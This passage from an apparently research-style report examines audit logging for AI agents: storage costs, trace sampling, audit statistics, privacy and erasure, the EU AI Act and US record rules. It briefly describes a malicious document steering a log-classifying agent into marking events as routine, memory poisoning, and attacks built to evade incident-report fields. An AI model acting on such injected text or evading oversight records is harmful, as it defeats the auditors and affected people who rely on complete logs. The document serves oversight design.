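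Judging an action can take much longer than recording it. In *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), signing and hashing take about 0.2 milliseconds, while a check by a language model takes 150 to 500 milliseconds. Checks can also be wrong. Aegis flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 harmless calls a day would set off 120 false alarms a day.

The system in *Authenticated Workflows* writes its audit log in the background so the agent doesn't have to wait, but a crash can destroy entries that are still in memory. For payments and external emails, a company would do better to make the agent wait until the entry is safely stored.

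Dai and colleagues measured how much space their ledger outside the harness needed in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs whose rules they had fixed in advance. The ledger has to hold 1.08 times as much data as the harness's own records, because it keeps one full copy of each record and adds 8 per cent for what the outside software saw. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the three harnesses rewrite their whole file after every step and the ledger kept each version. The ratio ranged from 2.64 for SWE-agent to 9.14 for aider, so a company should measure the ratio for its own agent before planning storage.

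Even a ledger 2.78 times the size of the records is affordable to store. If a company has 10,000 agent runs a month and each leaves a one-megabyte record, the records take up 10 gigabytes a month and the ledger another 28. A one-terabyte drive would hold two years of both.

Storing content could push these figures up. *Proof of Execution* excludes tool replies and retrieved documents from its storage figures, and the 512 bytes per entry in *Agent Flight Recorder* are far too few to hold a customer's file. Records of an agent that reads thousands of long documents need much more space, although the company can store each document once and refer to it by fingerprint in the entries.

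The main expense is having people read the records. If a reviewer needed five minutes per run, reviewing 10,000 runs a month would take 833 hours, or about five full-time employees' work. Few companies will pay for that, so people will read only some of the runs, but that alone doesn't justify discarding the records of the others.

### Why engineers keep only a sample

Engineers who monitor software often discard most of their data. *Sampling*, part of the documentation of the open-source monitoring project OpenTelemetry, describes two ways to choose which traces to keep. A trace is the record of one request's path through a system, so for an agent it would usually be one run. In head sampling, the software decides as early as possible whether to keep a trace, typically by using trace identifiers to select a fixed percentage. In tail sampling, it waits until the trace is complete or nearly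 so, which allows it to keep, for example, every trace that contains an error and 1 per cent of the rest.

Sampling suits debugging because faults repeat. If a bug affects 1 per cent of a million requests, a 1 per cent sample still contains about 100 examples, and an engineer may need only one.

An auditor usually asks about one particular action. If the company in the misdirected email case kept a random 1 per cent of its agent's runs, there would be a 1 per cent chance that it still had the run behind the complaint. Even if the agent had sent 50 such emails in independently sampled runs, the chance that any of them left a trace would be

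1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395, or 39.5 per cent.

It would take 299 such emails to raise that chance to 95 per cent. A single surviving trace would also not help the recipients of the other emails.

Sampling also makes a firm's silence less suspicious, because in the disclosure model a firm with a bad record can pass for one with no record. If only one firm in a hundred has a record of the relevant conduct, firms disclose only records that score above 49.9 out of 100, so nearly every firm with a below-average record can hide it. A firm's claim that it hadn't kept a run would usually be true, and nobody could tell when it was false.

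Tail sampling makes an incident's record more likely to be kept only if the incident matches the sampling rules. The misdirected email went out at normal speed and without an error message, so a rule that keeps errors and slow runs would probably discard its record. Tail sampling also lets an operator choose which records to keep after a run has ended, when the operator may already know the outcome. Head sampling is harder to abuse, but whoever assigns the identifiers could still give a run one that the sampler will drop.

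OpenTelemetry recommends considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second, and advises against it for systems that produce only tens of small traces a second or fewer. A company with 10,000 agent runs a month averages about one run every four minutes. An agent's trace is often bigger than a web request's, but this rate is far below the level at which OpenTelemetry recommends considering sampling. OpenTelemetry also suggests sending unsampled data to cheap storage. Engineers' monitoring screens can then show a sample while auditors still have access to the full record.

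### What a random audit sample can show

Auditors also sample, but they do it to estimate a rate. Suppose the mail gateway lists 100,000 emails that an agent sent in a year. An auditor draws 300 of them at random and looks for each in the agent's log. If a share r of the emails is missing from the log, the chance of finding all 300 is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when r is about 0.0099. If the auditor finds all 300, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the omission rate is below about 1 per cent.

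| Emails drawn, all found in the log | Upper limit on the omission rate (95% confidence) | Emails that could still be missing from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 4,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 990 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |

The limit depends mostly on the size of the sample and hardly on the size of the log. It also depends on who picks the emails. If half of the 100,000 emails were missing from the log, the operator could still hand the auditor 300 that were in it. The result would look just as good, but the auditor would learn nothing about the other 99,700.

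The auditor and the operator should therefore agree on the sample size, the list to draw from and the method of drawing before the period begins. The sample should be drawn only after the operator has lodged a checkpoint of its log, because an operator that knew the 300 sampled emails in advance could make sure it logged those.

The list also has to come from outside the log, because a list drawn from the log can't include emails the log missed. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) explains that if a company takes the number of expected events from its own log, the total omits the missing events and the coverage rate looks perfect. *Mandato* (2026) plans to measure its own logging system's coverage as the share of calls observed at the receiving end that have a matching log entry, including during restarts and outages. Its target is 100 per cent, and it treats any gap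 as a defect.

Random samples can expose a badly incomplete selection. At OpenAI, the first transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, according to an estimate based on random draws from the agents' message board. But a random sample is likely to miss a few deliberate omissions. If an operator hid ten of the 100,000 emails, a sample of 300 would have only a 3 per cent chance of including any of them.

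Software can compare all 100,000 entries with the gateway's list, so there is little reason to sample for missing ones. Auditors should reserve sampling for questions that need a person's judgement, such as whether an email disclosed something it shouldn't have. Here too, a clean sample of 300 could still miss hundreds of improper emails, but drawing it at random keeps the company from choosing which ones a person reads.

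### Recording more where the risk is higher

A company can also record risky actions in more detail than routine ones. Surapani and colleagues discuss keeping full provenance (the inputs, permissions and earlier steps behind an action) for high-risk actions and only summaries for the rest. Their concern is that one workflow may involve dozens of calls, several sub-agents and thousands of documents, and a complete map of how these depend on each other is slow to search.

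Brömme would require a company to record some events, including approvals and refusals, privileged tool calls, access to outside systems and exceptions to policy. The company would record other events when they look risky, such as repeated failed calls or unusual messages between agents. A component called the historian would label events as relevant and could nominate further material, such as discussions that may matter later.

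However, somebody has to judge the risk before anyone knows what will matter. A search of a contact database only reads data, so many policies would rate it as low-risk. Yet in Voroshilov's simulation of the asset manager, problems appeared far more often in the searches than in the emails. A policy that recorded emails in full and searches in outline could have left out the filters that the agent dropped.

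Whoever decides which events are relevant can also keep embarrassing ones out of the record. A manager might set the threshold for "high risk" just above the actions that cause complaints. If the historian is itself an agent, a malicious document might cause it to classify an event as routine. Brömme warns that the historian could become an "invisible relevance gatekeeper", and proposes keeping a signed record of each classification, with the event, the rule applied, the reason and the time.

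For events judged irrelevant, Brömme suggests sampling, monitoring or batch commitments. The paper doesn't set out a procedure or test one, but the three could work together like this:

1. Monitoring software checks that every event on the mandatory list has arrived.
2. The company puts each day's rejected events into a batch and lodges one fingerprint of the batch with its auditor.
3. The auditor draws events at random from the batch and reads them.

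If the auditor read 300 rejected events and found that none should have been kept, the historian's error rate would be below about 1 per cent, by the same calculation as before. The sample would probably miss a single embarrassing event. But if someone later complained about that event, the company would have to produce it or explain why it no longer could.

The company has to keep the content of each batch until the auditor has drawn a sample from it, because a fingerprint can't reproduce an event. So a company that uses this remedy still records nearly everything, at least for a while, and saves only on long-term storage and reading.

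### What a complete log exposes

Privacy is a better reason than cost to record less. The log of the misdirected email contains a customer's details, the recipient's address and an employee's request, with the time of each. A year of such entries could show when the employee starts work, how often they ask for help and which drafts they reject. A manager could use these entries to rate employees, even if the company introduced the log to check its agents. The log may also contain a password that a tool returned by mistake, or trade secrets such as prices in a draft contract.

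*When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that retaining everything gives developers and auditors unneeded access to workers' actions, users' content and credentials. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agent systems that it examines, 37 clearly described traces or monitoring of agents' actions, but only 9 clearly addressed privacy or surveillance. One person did most of the coding of these documents, and a company may have protections that it doesn't describe in public. The paper also cites Chappidi and colleagues, who found that record-keeping for accountability can provoke resistance in organisations. That resistance could leave gaps in the log, because an employee who feels watched may switch to an agent on a personal account that the company can't see.

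Surapani and colleagues call a complete log a high-value target. A company may keep its customer files, contracts and access rights in separately protected systems, but its agent's log can contain pieces of all three. Someone who broke into the log could read those pieces without breaking into the other systems.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. Checking whether an agent emailed the right people is a much stronger purpose for recording the recipients than the possibility that the record might be needed one day. People can also ask a company to erase their data, though the company may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. Surapani and colleagues add that agents complicate these duties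 when a task passes through several companies, because the companies have no shared way to collect the evidence.

Erasure also conflicts with a simple hash chain, in which deleting one customer's entry makes verification fail at the next.

### Keeping the evidence with less of the data

One response is to store fingerprints instead of content, as Sharif's log format does. This works well for a long document, but a fingerprint hides an email address poorly. Anyone with the simulated asset manager's list of 415 contacts could hash every address in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by hashing each address together with a long secret number. An auditor then needs that number to test whether a particular person received the email, and if the company destroys the number after a complaint, nobody can run the test.

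Encrypting individual fields is more flexible. The company can leave the time, tool and decision readable and encrypt the recipient and attachment under different keys, so an auditor can check recipients without seeing attachments. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses encryption to allow content to be erased without breaking a hash chain. Each entry's fingerprint covers the decision and a fingerprint of the content, but not the encrypted content itself, so the chain still verifies after that content is cleared. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry that records the redaction.

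*aiAuthZ* concludes that erasure and an unbroken audit history can coexist. The chain does stay intact, but the audit loses information. After the redaction, the log still shows that the gateway allowed an email at 10:02, but an auditor can no longer find out what the email disclosed. If the erased content was short and guessable, the erasure is also incomplete, because someone could check guesses against the remaining fingerprint. The method still improves on Anthropic's activity feed, which doesn't show when a chat disappears at the end of its retention period. With *aiAuthZ*, an auditor can see that the content existed and when the company removed it.

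A company can also limit who sees what. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends separate views for different readers, all linked to the same action identifier. For the misdirected email, they might look like this:

| Reader | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| Developer | The sequence of steps, errors and the state of the system |
| Auditor | The permission, the policy version, the decision and the origin of the data |
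| Employee who used the agent | What the agent sent, and what they can still change |
| Customer whose data the email disclosed | The action that concerned them, who is responsible, and how to have it corrected |

The operator prepares these views, so it could report selectively in any of them. An auditor with wider access can use the shared identifier to look up the entry behind a customer's view and check whether the view leaves out anything important. The company should also log who reads the records, since a manager who browses an employee's requests is using the records for something other than their intended purpose.

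A fixed retention period protects privacy and prevents a company from deleting records when it suits the company, provided the period is set before the company knows of a problem. The period can vary by field. A company might keep full content for a year and a bare outline of each action for several years, subject to any legal minimum. It should keep the content for longer than complaints usually take to arrive, and when a complaint does arrive, it should suspend deletion for the runs concerned.

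Privacy can also be an excuse for leaving information out. A company that omits recipients from its log on privacy grounds protects them, but it also prevents an auditor from checking whether the agent emailed the wrong people. The auditor should ask why the company didn't encrypt the addresses instead.

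## What do laws and technical standards require?

A company that leaves recipients' addresses out of its agent's log usually does not break any logging law. The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and not before December 2027. In the United States, older rules on business records and evidence can apply to an agent's log, but they mostly concern records that already exist.

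### Which agents count as high-risk?

A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, mentions biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among them. The products are those that EU safety legislation already covers, such as medical devices.

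Neither test depends on how freely an agent acts or how many tools it can call. An agent that looks up customers' records and emails them is not high-risk for that reason alone, even if one mistake could disclose thousands of people's data. The same agent normally becomes high-risk if the company uses it to rank job applicants. The bank's mortgage assistant in Ojewale and colleagues' scenario would be high-risk if it assessed customers' creditworthiness, but probably not if it only described products. The Act's 2024 text exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks within a listed use, unless they profile people.

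An office agent is unlikely to qualify as part of a product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, explains that a system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or automation.

The amendment also postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU's stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national supervision.

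Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A recruitment agent that a private company installs in early 2027 could therefore run for years before the Act requires any logging. Few agents stay unchanged for that long, but companies could argue about whether a new model version is a significant change of design.

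### What high-risk systems must log

Article 12 is a rule about design. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
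- helping the system's provider monitor it after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer monitor it in use

Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, called the operator in earlier sections, is the organisation that uses the system. A company that builds a recruitment agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

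Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate automatically (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*), and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

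Some default retention periods are shorter than the required six months. A company that used an agent for recruitment and relied on OpenAI's 30-day compliance logs would have to keep its own copies. Anthropic's audit log export covers the previous 180 days, which is one to four days short of six months. Customers can get the same events for longer through the Compliance API.

Both duties also apply only to logs that the provider or deployer controls. Suppose a vendor builds a recruitment agent on another company's model and sells it to an employer. The vendor is the system's provider and the employer is its deployer, but the company that runs the model is neither. That company may hold its own copy of every model call. Dai and colleagues found such copies useful as an outside check on a ledger, but on a plain reading, neither Article 19 nor Article 26 requires the model company to keep them.

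### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 specifies log fields for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. The logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

No such list exists for recruitment agents. Suppose an employer claims that a recruiter reviewed every rejection its agent proposed in March 2028.

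| What an auditor would need | What Article 12 requires for a recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| An entry for every proposed rejection | Ability to record events relevant to the three purposes |
| The name of the recruiter who reviewed it | No specific field |
| Evidence that nobody changed the entry later | Nothing |
| A second record that the agent's software did not write | Nothing |

The employer could meet Article 12 with a log that the agent's own harness writes and an administrator can edit. Zhao and colleagues argue that Article 12 logging isn't enough to check claims about agents, because the article doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them.

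Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, doesn't fill the gap. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a log of clicks on "approve" is not evidence that they can do either.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* adds that Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) prescribe no fields for tool calls, delegation or changes to an agent's memory. It also warns that six months may be too short to investigate an attacker who gradually plants false information in an agent's memory, because the earliest logs may be gone before anyone notices the attack.

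Article 12's general wording is defensible because the article has to cover recruitment software, exam scoring and medical devices, and a single list of log fields would suit few of them. Lawmakers left the details to technical standards, which are late.

### The logging standards

Two relevant standards are close to completion. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is a final draft. Zhao and colleagues report that it reached stage 50.20 on 28 August 2026, which means ISO's vote on the final text has begun. Such votes normally last eight weeks, so this one should close in late October. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, had the status "Under Approval" on 29 September 2026.

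The European standard could have more legal effect. If the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard, systems that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Companies may still comply in another way, but most will probably follow the standard to get this presumption.

Zhao and colleagues had not been able to read either text. The most important question for agents is whether the standards require logs to include the arguments of each tool call and to have a second writer besides the agent's harness. If a log written by the harness alone is enough, a company could follow the standard and still be unable to show that the log is complete.

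The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply several articles, including Articles 12 and 26, and could be more specific in them. The amended Act mentions agentic AI in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is qualified to check, but the code for agentic AI doesn't specify what an agent's log should contain.

### When must a company report an incident?

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act's 2024 text defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that a compromised agent does not trigger this duty unless harm results. For example, if an intruder took over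 a recruitment agent for a week, the provider would have to report it under Article 73 only if one of these harms followed.

The 2024 text of Article 73 generally gives the provider up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, with shorter limits for deaths and for critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency and said it wanted to finish investigating first. That would be a weak justification under such a rule. But Article 73 would probably not have covered that breach, because an agent that researches public spending on medicine isn't obviously high-risk.

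*Beyond Predictable Paths* gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 73 starts to apply, but under the amendment, the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Authorities probably could not enforce Article 73 before then, because it places a duty on providers of high-risk systems.

Article 26(5) will also require deployers that identify a serious incident to immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. They will also have to suspend use if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk. The misdirected email from the first section is more likely to fall under the GDPR's separate duty to report personal data breaches, normally within 72 hours.

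With some exceptions, companies that supply both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as Anthropic does with Cowork, report to the European Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities. The amendment lets the AI Office inspect these companies' premises, copy their records and order them to retain data, though such an order can't recover what a company never logged.

The AI Office can also punish incomplete answers, which is the closest the Act comes to a rule against selective reporting. If the Office requests information informally, the company may decline to answer, but any answer must be correct and not misleading. If it requests information by formal decision, it must also warn of fines for incomplete answers. A later article of the amendment makes incomplete replies to any "request" punishable, so it is less clear whether the Office can punish incomplete replies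 to informal requests. Under the 2024 text, incomplete answers to national authorities can also bring fines of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies.

These fines deter a company from withholding records only if the authority can learn that the records exist, for instance from a checkpoint, a second record or a witness.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, set out in Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice for such models. According to the code, companies can't reconstruct all the information about an incident afterwards. The code doesn't apply to companies that only deploy an agent.

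### What a report about an agent should contain

*Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, proposes a list of elements for reports on security incidents involving agents. According to the paper, existing schemes don't suit agents because an incident can unfold over many steps.

| Part of the report | What it should describe |
|---|---|
| The agent's run | Messages with the user, reasoning text, the source and version of external data, everything read or written, and the agent's autonomy |
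| What the agent could do and did | Limits of trust, tools with their versions, each call with its arguments and response, effects on the operating system, the agent's identity, the chain of delegation and authentication tokens |
| How agents worked together | The agents involved and their functions, the protocols that coordinated them, and all messages between them |

For autonomy, tools and the arrangement of agents, the list covers both the design and what happened during the incident. This is one of its best features. If a company designed its agent to ask for approval before every external email, but the agent sent the misdirected email without asking, a report on the design alone would be accurate but badly misleading.

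Other parts would be hard to supply. An operator can't report a model's full reasoning if the provider returns only a summary. Including authentication tokens is risky because anyone who obtains a working token can use it. An identifier for the token would usually be enough to trace who used it.

According to the paper, the reports themselves create risks. An attacker who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack that leaves no sign in the required fields, or could provoke an incident to make a company disclose confidential information. The paper therefore separates the evidence a company should log from the part it should disclose, and suggests different levels of detail for the public, for reproducing the incident and for courts. It does not specify which elements should be mandatory, so an operator could decide that for itself after an incident, which would give it considerable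 room to report selectively.

Companies may also report too little because they fear punishment or the loss of trade secrets. European aviation partly addresses this by combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, removing identifying details, and having a policy of not punishing people for reporting honestly. Such a policy would give a company's staff less reason to leave an embarrassing entry out of a report, although the company could still lose customers.

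### Three American rules about records

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 governs how broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or themselves) preserve records. Since amendments in 2022, a firm that stores records electronically can either use storage that prevents anyone from rewriting or erasing a record, or keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion that lets it recreate the original. The storage system must also automatically check that its storage processes are complete and accurate.

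If a broker-dealer's agent emails customers about the firm's business, the firm must keep those emails for at least three years. The rule doesn't mention logs of tool calls, so it may not cover the agent's searches of a contact database unless they form part of another required record. The firm might therefore keep the emails without a record of the searches, as at the simulated asset manager.

SEC Rule 17a-4 covers preservation, and Rule 17a-3 lists the records that a firm must create. These include a memorandum of each brokerage order, "whether executed or unexecuted", so a firm that recorded only completed trades would break Rule 17a-3. A similar rule for AI agents would require a company to record the emails an agent was blocked from sending as well as those it sent, but neither SEC rule contains such a general requirement.

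Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers the loss of any electronic information, including an agent's log, in federal lawsuits. The 2015 version applies if a party should have preserved information for a lawsuit, lost it because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures to cure that harm. The court may presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

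If the recipient of the misdirected email threatens to sue the next day and the company still lets its provider delete the agent's log after 30 days, the company may have failed to take reasonable steps. The rule's penalties don't apply if the mail gateway and the model provider still hold the missing information, so having a second system keep records also protects a careful company. If the company did not act with intent, the consequence under the rule is milder than under the audit standards on sampling, which may count the lost entry as a failed control.

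Rule 37(e) doesn't cover records that nobody ever made, so a company that never logged blocked emails hasn't lost any records under the rule. This gives companies some reason to log less, because they may later have to preserve and hand over any record they create. Other reasons to keep logs can outweigh this, such as needing them as evidence in the company's own defense.

Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and (14), in force since December 2017, make it easier to use machine records in court. Under 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that a record came from an electronic process that produces accurate results, so the party offering the record usually needs no witness to authenticate it. Under 902(14), a qualified person can certify that data is a true copy, typically by comparing the hash values of the copy and the original.

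A company could use both rules for an agent's log. The rules concern authenticity, so the other side can still dispute whether the log's contents are true or relevant. If the harness left an email out of the log, an exact copy will omit it too. Neither rule requires anyone to make a record or addresses missing records.

From 2028, Illinois SB 315 requires independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. It doesn't cover companies that only use agents, so under this law they can choose their own auditor or have none.

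### Guidance without legal force

Guidance on agents is more specific than the law. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, an international group from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society published ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, auditability, requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

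Under the guidance, developers should log an agent's inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and reasoning, including rejected plans. They should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should protect the logs, make them tamper-evident and set up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer should keep their records consistent.

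The group also says regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This overstates what the EU requires, because Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic recording but doesn't mention tamper-evidence. The auditability principle also doesn't require a second party to keep records, so an operator could follow it and still control the only record.

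The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far focused on agent identity. Its cybersecurity centre argues that organisations need to know how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents to get their full benefits. Identifying agents would help an auditor work out which one sent an email, but only if there is a record of the email.

NIST's draft AI 300-1, published in July 2026, contains templates for documenting models and datasets but leaves whole systems to future work. It therefore has no defined field for an approval step, which is part of the system around the model. Zhao has asked NIST to add a question about what determines whether an action the model requests takes effect.

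OWASP's 2026 list for agent applications is more useful to someone designing a log, because it recommends recording the arguments of tool calls. However, it is a list of security risks and countermeasures, and a company can say it follows the list without anyone checking.

The table compares the Singapore guidance with the EU and American rules that could apply to an operator. None requires the writer of the records to be independent of the operator. Those that require complete information mostly rely on the company to know, and admit, what is missing.

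| Instrument | Recording | Integrity | Completeness | Independent writer | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Yes, for high-risk systems | Not specified | Events relevant to three purposes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, rules on incidents and official requests | No, but the AI Office can order some companies to retain data | Not specified | Fines for incomplete answers | No | Yes, to authorities |
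| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Yes, for listed business records | Yes | Yes, for listed records | No | Yes, to regulators on request |
| Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) | No | Consequences for losing existing records | No | No | No; other court rules govern it |
| Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and (14) | No | Certificate for the process or copy | No | No | Only notice to the other side |
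| Singapore guidance (not binding) | Yes | Yes | Enough to reconstruct the agent's actions | No | To authorised parties and users |
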